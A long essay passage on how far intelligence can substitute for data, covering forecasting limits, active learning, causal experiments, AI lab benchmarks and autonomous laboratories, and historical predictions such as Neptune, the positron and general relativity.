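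Forecasts three and four weeks ahead have only a small advantage over historical averages. In a live contest described in *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026), only five models beat the averages at both ranges in autumn 2025, and seven did the following winter. The best one corrected the output of ECMWF's physics-based model. ECMWF (2026) reports that more models beat the averages as the year went on. Running a network for longer does not solve the problem either. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year, and some became unstable, drifted or failed to reproduce the seasons.

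### Predicting people's lives

AI Impacts also applies its argument to people. Chaos in networks of neurons can magnify errors in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. On this view, a superintelligence could not find the perfect manipulative message by trying thousands of them on a simulated victim. That may be right about simulation, but human con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains. AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not examined how well the most capable human manipulators do.

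The Fragile Families Challenge measured more directly how well researchers can predict what happens to people. Its organisers published the results in 2020. The data came from a study of thousands of families who had a child around 2000 in large US cities, and included 12,942 variables about each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* puts their number at 160, had to predict six outcomes at age 15, among them the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the answers for 2,121 children and had to predict those of others. The organisers scored the predictions with

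R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average).

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of 0. The best score for grades was 0.19, which means the winning method explained 19 percent of the variance. Its typical error was only 10 percent smaller than that from guessing the average for every child. Scores for the other outcomes were also low, though R² is hard to compare between grades and a rare event such as eviction, which affected 6 percent of the families in the training data.

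To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades had been much better or worse than predicted. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²].

Here X is everything recorded about a child, Y is the child's grade average, and f(X) is the prediction of Y. The first term on the right, irreducible error, is the variation in Y among children with identical records. No method can remove it without different data. The other term, learning error, is the distance between the prediction and the true mean of Y for those children. More examples or a better method could reduce it.

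The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. One girl's father died after the last survey used for prediction, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. She could see what was happening and easily corrected a problem that a forecast from age nine had missed. Other causes existed earlier but were not in the data. An elderly neighbour had got one girl ready for school every morning. Another girl had physical fights with her mother, but the lowest option on the form for describing their relationship was "not very close", which she chose.

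Learning error is probably large as well. Even if every variable had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, and the teams had only 2,121 examples. Adding a question about helpful neighbours might reduce the irreducible error, but the method would then have to learn how one more variable relates to the outcome from the same number of examples.

These stories show how predictions fail, but not how often each cause matters. Many children lose a parent without their grades falling, and people who know an outcome tend to find reasons for it. Lundberg and colleagues do not calculate how much of the total error is irreducible. The score of 0.19 therefore reflects what 160 teams could extract from those records with the methods of the time. A better method might extract more.

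Newer models have done well on a related task. In *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), language models used essays by members of a British group born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. They did about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The outcomes, country and records all differed from those in the Challenge, so we can't infer whether such a model would beat 0.19 there. An essay may also reveal things about a child that thousands of survey answers leave out, in which case part of the success would be due to the data. A model also could not have learned from an essay written at nine that the child's father would die a few years later.

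## Choosing observations and experiments well

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had to use answers to questions that other people had chosen years earlier. A researcher who suspected that helpful neighbours mattered could not go back and ask about them. Researchers who can decide what to observe next are much better placed, and this is where intelligence most reduces the amount of data needed.

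### Ten tests instead of a thousand

Suppose a glue holds below some temperature and fails above it. An engineer knows the cut-off lies between 0 and 100 °C and wants to find it to within about 0.1 °C. If the engineer tests samples at random temperatures, the cut-off must lie between the hottest sample that held and the coolest that failed. This gap averages about 200/n degrees after n tests, so a thousand tests leave a gap of about 0.2 °C. The midpoint of that gap is within 0.1 °C of the cut-off about 86 percent of the time.

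The engineer could instead test at 50 °C, then at 75 if the glue held or 25 if it failed, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to 100/1,024, or just under 0.1 °C. Researchers call this *active learning*, because the learner chooses which examples to see. Each chosen test is equally likely to pass or fail, so its result gives one full bit of information, the most a pass-or-fail test can give. Finding the temperature this precisely takes about 10 bits, like the combination of the burglar's lock, so ten tests is close to the minimum. Most random tests only confirm what the engineer already knows. After 100 of them, the next has about a 2 percent chance of falling inside the remaining range.

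How much work a well-chosen test saves depends on whether it can split the possibilities evenly. If a machine rattles at only one of a thousand speeds, each quiet test rules out only the speed tested. Going through the speeds in order takes about 500 tests on average, and picking them at random, with repeats allowed, takes about 1,000, so choosing well only halves the number of tests.

Noise also reduces the benefit of choosing experiments well. Suppose the glue fails 51 percent of the time at 0.1 °C above the cut-off and 49 percent at 0.1 °C below it. Telling those two temperatures apart is the same problem the casino inspector faced, and takes about 6,800 tests for a 5 percent chance of error either way.

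Slow results also cause a problem when each test depends on the previous result. If a sample has to age for a month before the engineer can test it, ten tests in a row take ten months. Testing 1,023 evenly spaced temperatures at once takes one month. A compromise is to test 31 temperatures that divide the range into 32 equal parts, and then test 31 more within the part that contains the answer. That takes 62 samples and two months.

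### Watching and intervening

For some questions, no number of passive records is enough. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds this:

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Take a vitamin | 400 | 100 |
| Don't take it | 100 | 400 |

Perhaps the vitamin works, and a random half of people take it, which raises their chance of being healthy from 20 to 80 percent. Or perhaps it does nothing, and half of all people are healthy anyway. Healthy people might just be keener on vitamins, so that 80 percent of them take it, compared with 20 percent of ill people. Both explanations predict exactly the same table, so surveying a million more people would not change their relative odds, just as watching an apple fall could not distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's.

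If a doctor gave all 1,000 people the vitamin, 800 would be healthy in one story and only 500 in the other. Giving it to about 25 people picked at random would be enough to tell which story is true, again with a 5 percent chance of error whichever one that is.

This is an example of a general result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard published in 2022. It builds on Judea Pearl's division of questions into three levels: what occurs together, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened if things had been different. The theorem states that the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next. For example, for nearly every causal system, there is another that would produce the same data when passively observed but respond differently to some intervention.

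Assumptions can sometimes take the place of an experiment. If a lottery decided who received the vitamin, the survey would be as good as an experiment. In the 1950s, nobody could randomly assign people to smoke, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. If a hidden factor explained the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of such a factor. Cornfield and his colleagues needed no new experiment, but they had to judge which hidden causes were plausible.

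Old records may also contain the results of other people's interventions. A language model trained on thousands of reports of drug trials has much more than passive data. The theorem limits what the model can infer about an untried intervention when past trials and reasonable assumptions do not cover it.

### How few experiments can settle a causal map

Suppose a scientist wants to know which of N variables directly affect which others, and can randomise any number of them in each experiment. Randomising a variable means setting its value by chance, which cuts it off from its usual causes. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough.

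Each pair of variables generally needs two tests. If the scientist randomises A but not B, and B varies with A when the other variables are held fixed, then A directly affects B. If B does not vary with A, either B affects A or they have no direct link, and the scientist can find out which by observing both without intervening.

The scientist can test many pairs of variables at once by numbering the variables in binary, from 000 to 111 if there are eight. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other. A fourth round, in which the scientist only observes, completes the causal map.

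For 1,024 variables, this method takes 11 experiments. A scientist who can randomise only eight variables at a time needs 319, and a scientist limited to one at a time needs 1,023. No strategy can do better in the worst case.

The proof assumes that the variables have no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that the way cases enter the sample does not bias the results. It also assumes that each experiment reveals the exact statistical relations between the variables, which might take thousands of measurements. Genes often regulate one another in loops, and Eberhardt and colleagues note that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising it. The figure of 11 experiments is therefore not an estimate of how many a living cell would require.

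### How well AI models choose experiments

AI models are still much better at interpreting experiments than at choosing them, according to a test from Gamow Labs, a company that produces biology data for AI developers. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They gave five models the evidence available at the time, but not the laboratory's decision, and graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The models met 47 percent of the criteria for identifying something, but only 21 percent of those for choosing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

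In one task, a compound that kills cells also set off an early burst of activity in NF-κB, a protein that switches genes on. Nobody had tested whether the burst caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five models designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra a hint: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

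Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint to five decisions that every model had got wrong, and GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. The hints contained no new biology, so the model evidently had the knowledge it needed. But the researchers ran each hinted task only once, and knowing where to look is a large part of designing an experiment. The company is also seeking customers for such tasks, and it made the easy ones harder. It treated the laboratory's decision as the correct answer, although the laboratory may not always have made the best choice.

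*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) lets models design and run experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories. In each of its 52 tasks, a second AI agent plays the laboratory. If the real laboratory ran the same experiment, the agent returns the recorded result. Otherwise, it uses programs based on that laboratory's data to produce one. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45 out of 100, while a route that followed the experts' records averaged 97.8.

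Wan and Zhu also tested two models without letting them run any experiments, and neither passed any task. The scoring partly guarantees this, because it requires evidence gathered during the run. In a separate check, however, Claude Opus 5.5 could work out the answer without data for only two of the 52 tasks.

Extra experiments did not help much either. Of Opus 5.5's 21 failed runs, only eight had used at least 90 percent of their budget, and doubling the budget turned only two into passes. Its most common mistake was to accept an explanation without running a test that could refute it. When a sugar measurement on oysters came out about 30 percent too low, the model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause. It never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which was delivering only about 70 percent of the sample.

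Models do better when someone has already listed the possible experiments. *Autonomous Science Bench*, by Wen and Liu (2026) of Northwestern University, tests models on six campaigns of this kind, built from published studies. In one, a model chooses 384 of 20,000 variants of an enzyme in four batches, and sees the results of each batch before choosing the next. It has to find enough good variants and submit a program that ranks variants it has never measured. The best of ten set-ups passed 72 percent of its trials, but all ten together passed the hardest campaign in only five of 30 trials. Wen and Liu set the pass marks so that plans that ignored the results would nearly always fail, so a pass is good evidence that a model was learning from its measurements.

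### Gemini in working laboratories

Google has tested its own models on physical experiments. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted recipes for three semiconductors to a particular laboratory within minutes. All three materials, single layers of molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, grew at the first attempt.

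Haozhe Wang of Duke University, whose group worked with Google, had often heard students say that a material needed a few more months of trials. In *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, an interview with Wang, Sun (孙, 2026) explains that published recipes often depend on one laboratory's equipment and habits. The model therefore combined the literature with a description of what Wang's laboratory had.

Much of this saving came from earlier observation. Scientists had been growing these semiconductors for more than a decade, and the model could draw on their published results. It had less information to use when Wang's group tried to make an MXene, a layered material the laboratory had not made before. The model suggested replacing a dangerous ingredient with a safer powder and wrote more than 200 recipes. The researchers needed about 25 experiments to see the signal they were looking for, and they have yet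 to confirm the material's atomic structure.

Three first-attempt successes are impressive, but they do not show how often the recipes would work again. Jiaheng Zhang, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Sun that repeatability was one of the next things to check. Wang does not call the process fully automatic, because people remain essential to it.

### Laboratories that run themselves

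Autonomous laboratories connect software that picks experiments to robots that carry them out. They are especially good at running many similar experiments without a break. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days and improved a light-driven catalyst sixfold. *Qumus* (2026) describes a robotic laboratory that can plan and carry out the production of a graphene flake when a user asks for one.

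The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes, bakes and measures powders day and night, at about 100 times the pace of a human researcher. But the robots cannot always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student may have to fix the problem remotely from bed (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). People also improve the machines and decide what to test next.

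The A-Lab's speed did not prevent mistakes in interpretation. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days, but outside scientists doubted that the materials were new and that the data supported the claims. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that a correction in January 2026 revised the claims about novelty and synthesis.

People also decide which experiments a laboratory can run. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), AI models propose research, run the instruments and review the results, but humans assembled the apparatus and set limits on its voltage and power. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that many autonomous laboratories only choose temperatures, concentrations and similar settings within a range fixed beforehand. Such a laboratory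 could not have moved from mapping the Sun's dark lines to heating sodium in a flame unless someone had given it the equipment.

People contribute some knowledge that is not in the written record. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a craft that scientists build up over years of practice and failure, such as knowing how to get a line of cells to grow. Current models lack much of this craft.

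### Fewer experiments, but not always faster ones

Suppose a biologist runs 50 experiments on cells. Each takes two weeks and depends on the result of the one before, so the work takes nearly two years. A biologist who chose experiments better and needed only ten would finish in 20 weeks. A mind that thought a million times faster but chose no better would save only the time the first biologist spends thinking between experiments.

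Reilly and colleagues, like Kelly, regard the time that biological experiments take as "irreducible". That is true of a particular experiment on particular cells, but a good designer can sometimes run several experiments at once or find a quicker one that answers the same question. A robot can also start the next experiment overnight.

Doctors often try to save time by measuring an early sign instead of the outcome they care about. A drug's effect on blood pressure shows up in weeks, while its effect on heart attacks takes years. But someone has to establish that the early sign is a reliable guide. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in 1989 researchers running a large trial reported that patients on two of the drugs were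 dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo.

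## Discoveries that theory reached first and discoveries that needed experiment

The doctors who prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeats had a reasonable theory, and it took a trial to show that it was wrong. Theorists in physics and astronomy have sometimes done better, correctly describing an object or effect before anyone recognised it in an observation. Strictly, an *anticipation* is a specific claim about something unobserved that a later observation confirms. Explaining a known anomaly doesn't qualify, though it may be just as hard. An anticipation can still draw on existing data.

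### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s astronomers had over 60 years of recorded positions for Uranus, plus older sightings by observers who had mistaken it for a star. The planet had strayed from its calculated path by up to about two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each assumed that Newton's law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

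They also needed a distance for the planet. *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (Kent, 2011) says both took it from the Titius–Bode law, a pattern in the spacing of the known planets. In units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the law puts planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ. That gives 19.6 for Uranus, which is nearly right, and 38.8 for the next planet. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest in Berlin looked where Le Verrier had suggested and found Neptune in under an hour, 52 arcminutes from the predicted spot. A random guess along the band of sky where planets move would come that close about once in 200 tries, so the prediction supplied nearly 8 bits of information.

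The predicted orbit was much less accurate. Le Verrier had refined the average distance to 36.2, but *Legacy and Refinements* gives the true figure as 30.1. His planet was also about twice as heavy as Neptune. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, overstated the role of luck when he concluded in 1847 that the discovery was "a happy accident". *They Told The Story*, a history of the predictions, reports that a more exact version of Le Verrier's calculation misses by only 16 arcminutes, which is hard to explain by luck alone. His orbit was a long oval that brought the planet in to a distance of 32.2 in 1830, close to Neptune's real distance in the decades when it pulled hardest on Uranus.

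Neptune also appeared in older records. Scientific American (2025) recounts that Galileo saw it in 1612 and 1613, and that James Challis in Cambridge saw it twice in August 1846 while searching for it. Observers in Paris recorded it on two nights in May 1795, but they assumed the change in its position was their own mistake.

Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury. In 1859 he put the unexplained shift in its orbit at 38 arcseconds a century, which later astronomers raised to 43, and proposed unseen matter closer to the Sun. An amateur soon claimed to have watched a small planet cross the Sun. Astronomers searched for this planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it does not exist. An unseen mass or a flaw in Newton's law could have caused the anomaly in either Uranus's orbit or Mercury's. Le Verrier could not tell which from Mercury's orbit alone, and his success with Neptune made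 an unseen mass look more likely, though that explanation was wrong.

### Two predicted particles

In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that obeyed both quantum mechanics and special relativity. He already knew the electron's charge, mass and spin, and the fine detail of hydrogen's spectrum. Relativity relates a particle's energy E to its momentum p and mass m by

E = ±√(p²c² + m²c⁴).

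Physicists would normally discard solutions with negative energy, but in Dirac's theory an ordinary electron could drop into a negative-energy state. He therefore supposed that other electrons already filled those states. A gap among them would behave like a positively charged particle. Dirac first took the gaps to be protons, although a proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Robert Oppenheimer objected that electrons would then fall into the gaps and ordinary atoms would vanish almost at once. Hermann Weyl showed that a gap must have the same mass as an electron. In 1931 Dirac predicted a new particle, the anti-electron, now called the positron. Carl Anderson photographed its track in 1932, though he had not set out to test the prediction.

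The objections to Dirac's first answer were calculations, so he needed no new measurement to correct it, and a better reasoner could have predicted the positron in 1928.

The Higgs boson was found 48 years after it was predicted. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other physicists proposed a field filling all of space to explain how the particles that carry a force could have mass without spoiling the symmetry of the equations. Higgs pointed out that the field would have a particle of its own. In 1967 Steven Weinberg applied the idea to the weak nuclear force, whose very short range suggested heavy carriers. The theory specified how a Higgs boson of any given mass would decay, but not the mass itself. In 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the particle and measured its mass at about 133 times that of a proton. Theory had described the particle well enough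 for experimenters to recognise it, but they still had to build a collider to confirm that it existed and learn its mass.

### What Einstein had to work with

People who trust theory cite general relativity more than any other example, and Einstein's notebooks and letters record its development in detail. John Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, contrasts it with Einstein's work of 1905. Special relativity was implicit in a century of experiments on electricity and magnetism, and the idea that light comes in packets was implicit in measurements of heat radiation. For general relativity, Einstein's main empirical guide was the old observation that all bodies fall with the same acceleration.

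Under special relativity, no influence travels faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly. In 1907 Einstein considered ways to adjust Newton's law to remove this conflict. In the adjusted versions, a body moving sideways fell slightly more slowly than one dropped from rest. Other physicists thought the effect too small to matter, as Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone*, but Einstein believed that all bodies fall with exactly the same acceleration. He later recalled trusting this before he knew of Loránd Eötvös's experiments, which eventually confirmed it to a few parts in a billion.

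Einstein then imagined a physicist in a closed box in empty space, with something pulling the box steadily upwards. Everything the physicist drops seems to fall at the same rate, as it would under gravity. According to Einstein's *principle of equivalence*, no experiment inside the box could show whether the box was being pulled or was at rest under gravity. Light crossing the pulled box would seem to curve downwards, so gravity must bend light too.

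By 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, in which the speed of light c varied from place to place and took over the role of Newton's gravitational potential. Its equation was

∇²c = k·c·σ,

where σ is the density of matter, k is a constant, and ∇²c measures how c at a point compares with its surroundings. Einstein then found that masses fastened to a rigid frame could set themselves in motion, which violates the conservation of momentum. He repaired the equation by adding a term:

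∇²c = k·(c·σ + |∇c|²/(2kc)).

Einstein added a term for the energy of the gravitational field to his equation so that momentum would be conserved. The field inside an accelerating box then satisfied the equation only over tiny regions, so he gave up the general form of his equivalence principle. Norton argues that routine requirements like momentum conservation and agreement with Newton's theory for weak fields guided Einstein more reliably than his famous thought experiments did.

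In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann described gravity as curved spacetime and came close to the right equations, but rejected them because the equations seemed not to reduce to Newton's law. Einstein expected space around the Sun to be flat, though in the correct theory it is curved. He published different equations, which were wrong.

*Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested the 1913 theory on Mercury. Their first answer for the anomaly in the planet's perihelion motion was about 1,800 arcseconds a century, which Einstein marked as independently checked. It was 100 times too large because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy, and the formula squares the Sun's mass. Calculated correctly, the theory gave 18 arcseconds, while astronomers at the time put the anomaly at 45 ± 5.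 Einstein kept quiet about the result and continued working on the theory.

If ±5 is one standard deviation and nothing else disturbs Mercury, that measurement favours a theory predicting 43 over one predicting 18 by about two million to one, or 21 bits. But other causes were possible. Hugo von Seeliger had proposed in 1906 that dust near the Sun explained the anomaly. Einstein and Besso looked for a contribution from the Sun's rotation, but it was far too small and in the wrong direction. Janssen and Renn consider Einstein's decision to carry on "perfectly rational".

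An eclipse in August 1914 nearly provided another test. Erwin Freundlich went to the Crimea to measure how much the Sun bends starlight, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. The 1913 theory predicted only half the bending that the final theory did, so a successful measurement would have contradicted it.

In 1915 Einstein realised that the theory also failed for rotating systems and that his argument for its uniqueness was faulty. In November he returned to equations that hold in any coordinates and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The third accounted for Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and the fourth contained the final equations.

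Textbooks now use a shorter derivation, which shows how much a few requirements can do. Suppose that gravity is curvature, that the equations hold in all coordinates, and that they contain second derivatives only in the simplest, linear way. The part describing curvature can then combine just two quantities, written R_μν and g_μν R. Conservation of energy and momentum fixes their proportions, which gives

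R_μν − ½ g_μν R = κT_μν,

where T_μν describes matter and energy. Agreement with Newton fixes the constant κ.

Einstein had all the observations he needed by 1907, and a better reasoner could have saved several years. But without observations of Mercury's orbit, even a perfect reasoner would have struggled to choose between general relativity and a rival theory that Gunnar Nordström developed in 1912 and 1913. Nordström's theory also conserved energy, agreed with Newton for weak fields and made bodies fall at the same rate. Wolfgang Pauli dismissed it in 1921 as an empirical blunder because it predicted no bending of light and did not explain Mercury's orbit, according to *The Genesis of General Relativity* (2017). But in 1913 nobody had measured the bending, and Einstein's own theory at the time also got Mercury's orbit wrong.

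By the strict definition, Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit but anticipated the bending of light. Arthur Eddington and colleagues measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919. Their results favoured Einstein's prediction, and radio astronomers have since confirmed it far more precisely.

### How Einstein's success bears on the argument

In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that Einstein worked out what the known laws of physics had in common and used it to predict the next one. On this account, Einstein still depended on data but made much better use of it than other people did. This fits the history well, and it also shows how much more information he had than an observer with three frames of a falling apple.

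Yudkowsky also wrote that Einstein made no mistakes that would have needed further experimental evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments that one of the main reasons Einstein gave up his 1913 theory was that it gave the wrong result for Mercury's orbit, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Janssen and Renn confirm that Einstein listed this among his reasons in a letter in November 1915.

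Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) defends Einstein's remark that he would have felt sorry for God if the 1919 measurements had gone against him. Yudkowsky argues that picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, so Einstein must have had at least that much when he wrote down the right equations, and probably enough to be nearly certain of them. The economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists believe they are right and are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Einstein's letters lend this objection some support. In March 1914, Einstein told Besso that he no longer doubted his theory, whether or not the eclipse observation succeeded, but the theory he had at that point was wrong.

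Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind draws a different lesson in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes induction (generalising from many cases) and deduction (working out what follows from premises) from *abduction* (proposing a new explanation for a surprising fact). Newton's law fitted almost everything, he argues, so a program that looks for compact descriptions of data would have had little to improve. It might have patched the law instead, as the astronomer Asaph Hall did in 1894 when he changed the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. That change explains Mercury's orbit but, as others later showed, does not fit the Moon's. Deduction could not help either, because it needs premises. Zahavy concludes that Einstein made an abductive leap by imagining what falling feels like. He thinks a language model could derive general relativity from Einstein's premises but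 could not come up with them.

The data look scarce only if we consider gravity by itself. Newton's law conflicted with special relativity, and the equal fall of all bodies was an unexplained coincidence, so a new theory of gravity could make the description of physics as a whole much more compact. Einstein's thought experiment about falling may not be essential either. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a reply to Zahavy noting that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction, starting from quantum theory and a massless spin-2 particle that carries gravity. This route still needs observation to settle the particle's spin, because a spin-0 particle leads to a theory like Nordström's, which physicists rule out because it predicts that gravity doesn't bend light, and observations show that it does.

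In 1900 Max Planck introduced packets of energy to explain a formula he had found about two months earlier, which fitted new measurements of heat radiation. Balani and Panda offer Planck as an example of a leap that data did not drive. They inaccurately say he introduced the packets because classical physics predicted that hot objects would radiate infinite energy.

### When reasoning about nature went wrong

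Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that people know Euclid's geometry to be true of space without observing it, because space is the form in which the mind arranges what it perceives. In the following century mathematicians developed other geometries that were equally consistent. According to general relativity, space near the Sun departs slightly from Euclid's rules, which causes half of the bending of starlight there. Some of Kant's defenders say he was describing human perception, not the surroundings of stars. If so, astronomers have not refuted him, but his argument also gives no information about those surroundings. Flat space is such a natural assumption that Einstein still expected it around the Sun in 1913, while he was working to replace Newton's theory of gravity.

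Eddington, who had helped to confirm Einstein's theory, later tried to derive the constants of nature from pure thought. One of them, the fine-structure constant, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Eddington counted the independent entries in a symmetric 16-by-16 table, 16 × 17/2, and announced that the constant's inverse was exactly 136. When better measurements pointed to 137, he added one and gave a new justification. The modern value is about 137.036, and few physicists ever accepted either derivation.

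When a flexible argument produces a number that was already known, the match is weak evidence for the argument. Dirac's equation, by contrast, gave an answer that he did not want and that matched no known particle.

### Discoveries that nobody was looking for

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 when a screen glowed near a covered electrical tube. Physicists already had equations that allowed light of any wavelength, and Hermann von Helmholtz had used them to suggest that very short waves would pass through matter. Several experimenters had noticed photographic plates fogging near such tubes. A better reasoner might have connected these facts and proposed the right experiment, but would still have needed its result to learn that the tubes were producing the waves.

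In 1896, Henri Becquerel was looking for X-rays from glowing minerals when he found that uranium salts darkened a photographic plate in a closed drawer. Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor had reported much the same effect around 1860. Someone who read the old reports carefully could therefore have found radioactivity decades earlier, at least as an unexplained radiation that needed no sunlight. But no one could have worked out from what was known at the time how fast radium decays or how much energy it releases.

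Superconductivity was harder to predict. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory in Leiden cooled mercury to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and its electrical resistance abruptly vanished. Some physicists had expected resistance to fall gradually in the cold, and others had expected it to rise. The explanation depends on quantum mechanics, which did not exist until the mid-1920s. Physicists then had the necessary laws and knew what they had to explain, but they did not explain it until 1957. Reasoning could not have replaced the observation in 1911, but by 1930 a much better mind might have predicted superconductivity without it.

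Physicists discovered the muon, a particle about 207 times as heavy as an electron, in cosmic rays in 1936. The year before, Hideki Yukawa had predicted a particle of about that mass to carry the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and for a decade many physicists thought the muon was that particle. Experiments in the 1940s showed that muons barely respond to that force, and in 1947 physicists found Yukawa's particle, the pion. The muon resembles a heavy electron, and no law known in 1935 required such a particle, so even a perfect reasoner could at most have listed it among many possible ones.

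In 1998 two teams used exploding stars to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down, and found that it was speeding up. This discovery was better anticipated than the others. Einstein's equations permit an extra constant that makes expansion accelerate, and he had added it in 1917 for a different purpose. In 1995 Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt argued that existing evidence, including the ages of the oldest stars, favoured such a constant. A careful reasoner could therefore have considered acceleration likely before 1998, but only because of other observations, since the equations do not determine the constant's value and simple estimates from quantum theory are too large by a factor of roughly 10¹²⁰.

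### What a fair count would need

These cases do not show how often theorists are right, because people remember successes and forget most failures. If a thousand theorists each publish a claim with a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten will be right, and a history containing only those ten would make theorising look very reliable. Yudkowsky acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that the people in the history books tend to be those who reached the truth first, from the least evidence.

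A fair count would first list every specific prediction that theorists published in some field and period, then check the results. For unseen planets, the list would include Neptune, Vulcan and the planet that Percival Lowell calculated lay beyond Neptune. Lowell's calculations led to the search that found Pluto in 1930, but Pluto is far too light to have caused the effects he was trying to explain. For particles, the list would include the positron, the Higgs boson and the partner particles that many theorists expected CERN's collider to find, but that it had not found by 2025. It would also include a 1974 theory that predicted proton decay at a rate that experiments ruled out within about a decade.

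The count would also have to record how many attempts each theorist made. Adams produced six solutions for the new planet in 1845 and 1846, according to the American Physical Society (APS), and some of them sent Challis to the wrong part of the sky. Historians writing in Scientific American in 2004 concluded that Adams deserves no credit for the discovery. Precise predictions should count for more than vague ones, since anyone can predict that a larger telescope will show something new. Accidental discoveries would need the same scrutiny, because a story about luck can leave out precursors like Niépce's plates.

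Norton (2000) argues in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* that Einstein came to trust mathematical simplicity because of general relativity, after concluding that neglecting it had delayed him by three years. He then spent most of his last three decades using it to look for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, but did not find one. He knew far more mathematics than he had in 1907, but this time he had no clue as good as the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate.

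## Tests of AI models on rediscovering physical theories

Researchers can control what an AI model has read, so they can test how much evidence it needs to rediscover a theory. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

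A success would show that the records of 1911, together with the assumptions built into the system, were enough to reach general relativity. Confirming the theory would still have required later observations, such as those of the 1919 eclipse. The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had published his principle of equivalence in 1907 and argued in 1911 that gravity bends light. A system that had read those papers would already have the principle of equivalence, which Zahavy thinks a language model could not come up with, so a cutoff before 1907 would test that claim better.

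A failure would more likely be due to the system or its training than to insufficient data, since Einstein succeeded with hardly any observations made after 1911.

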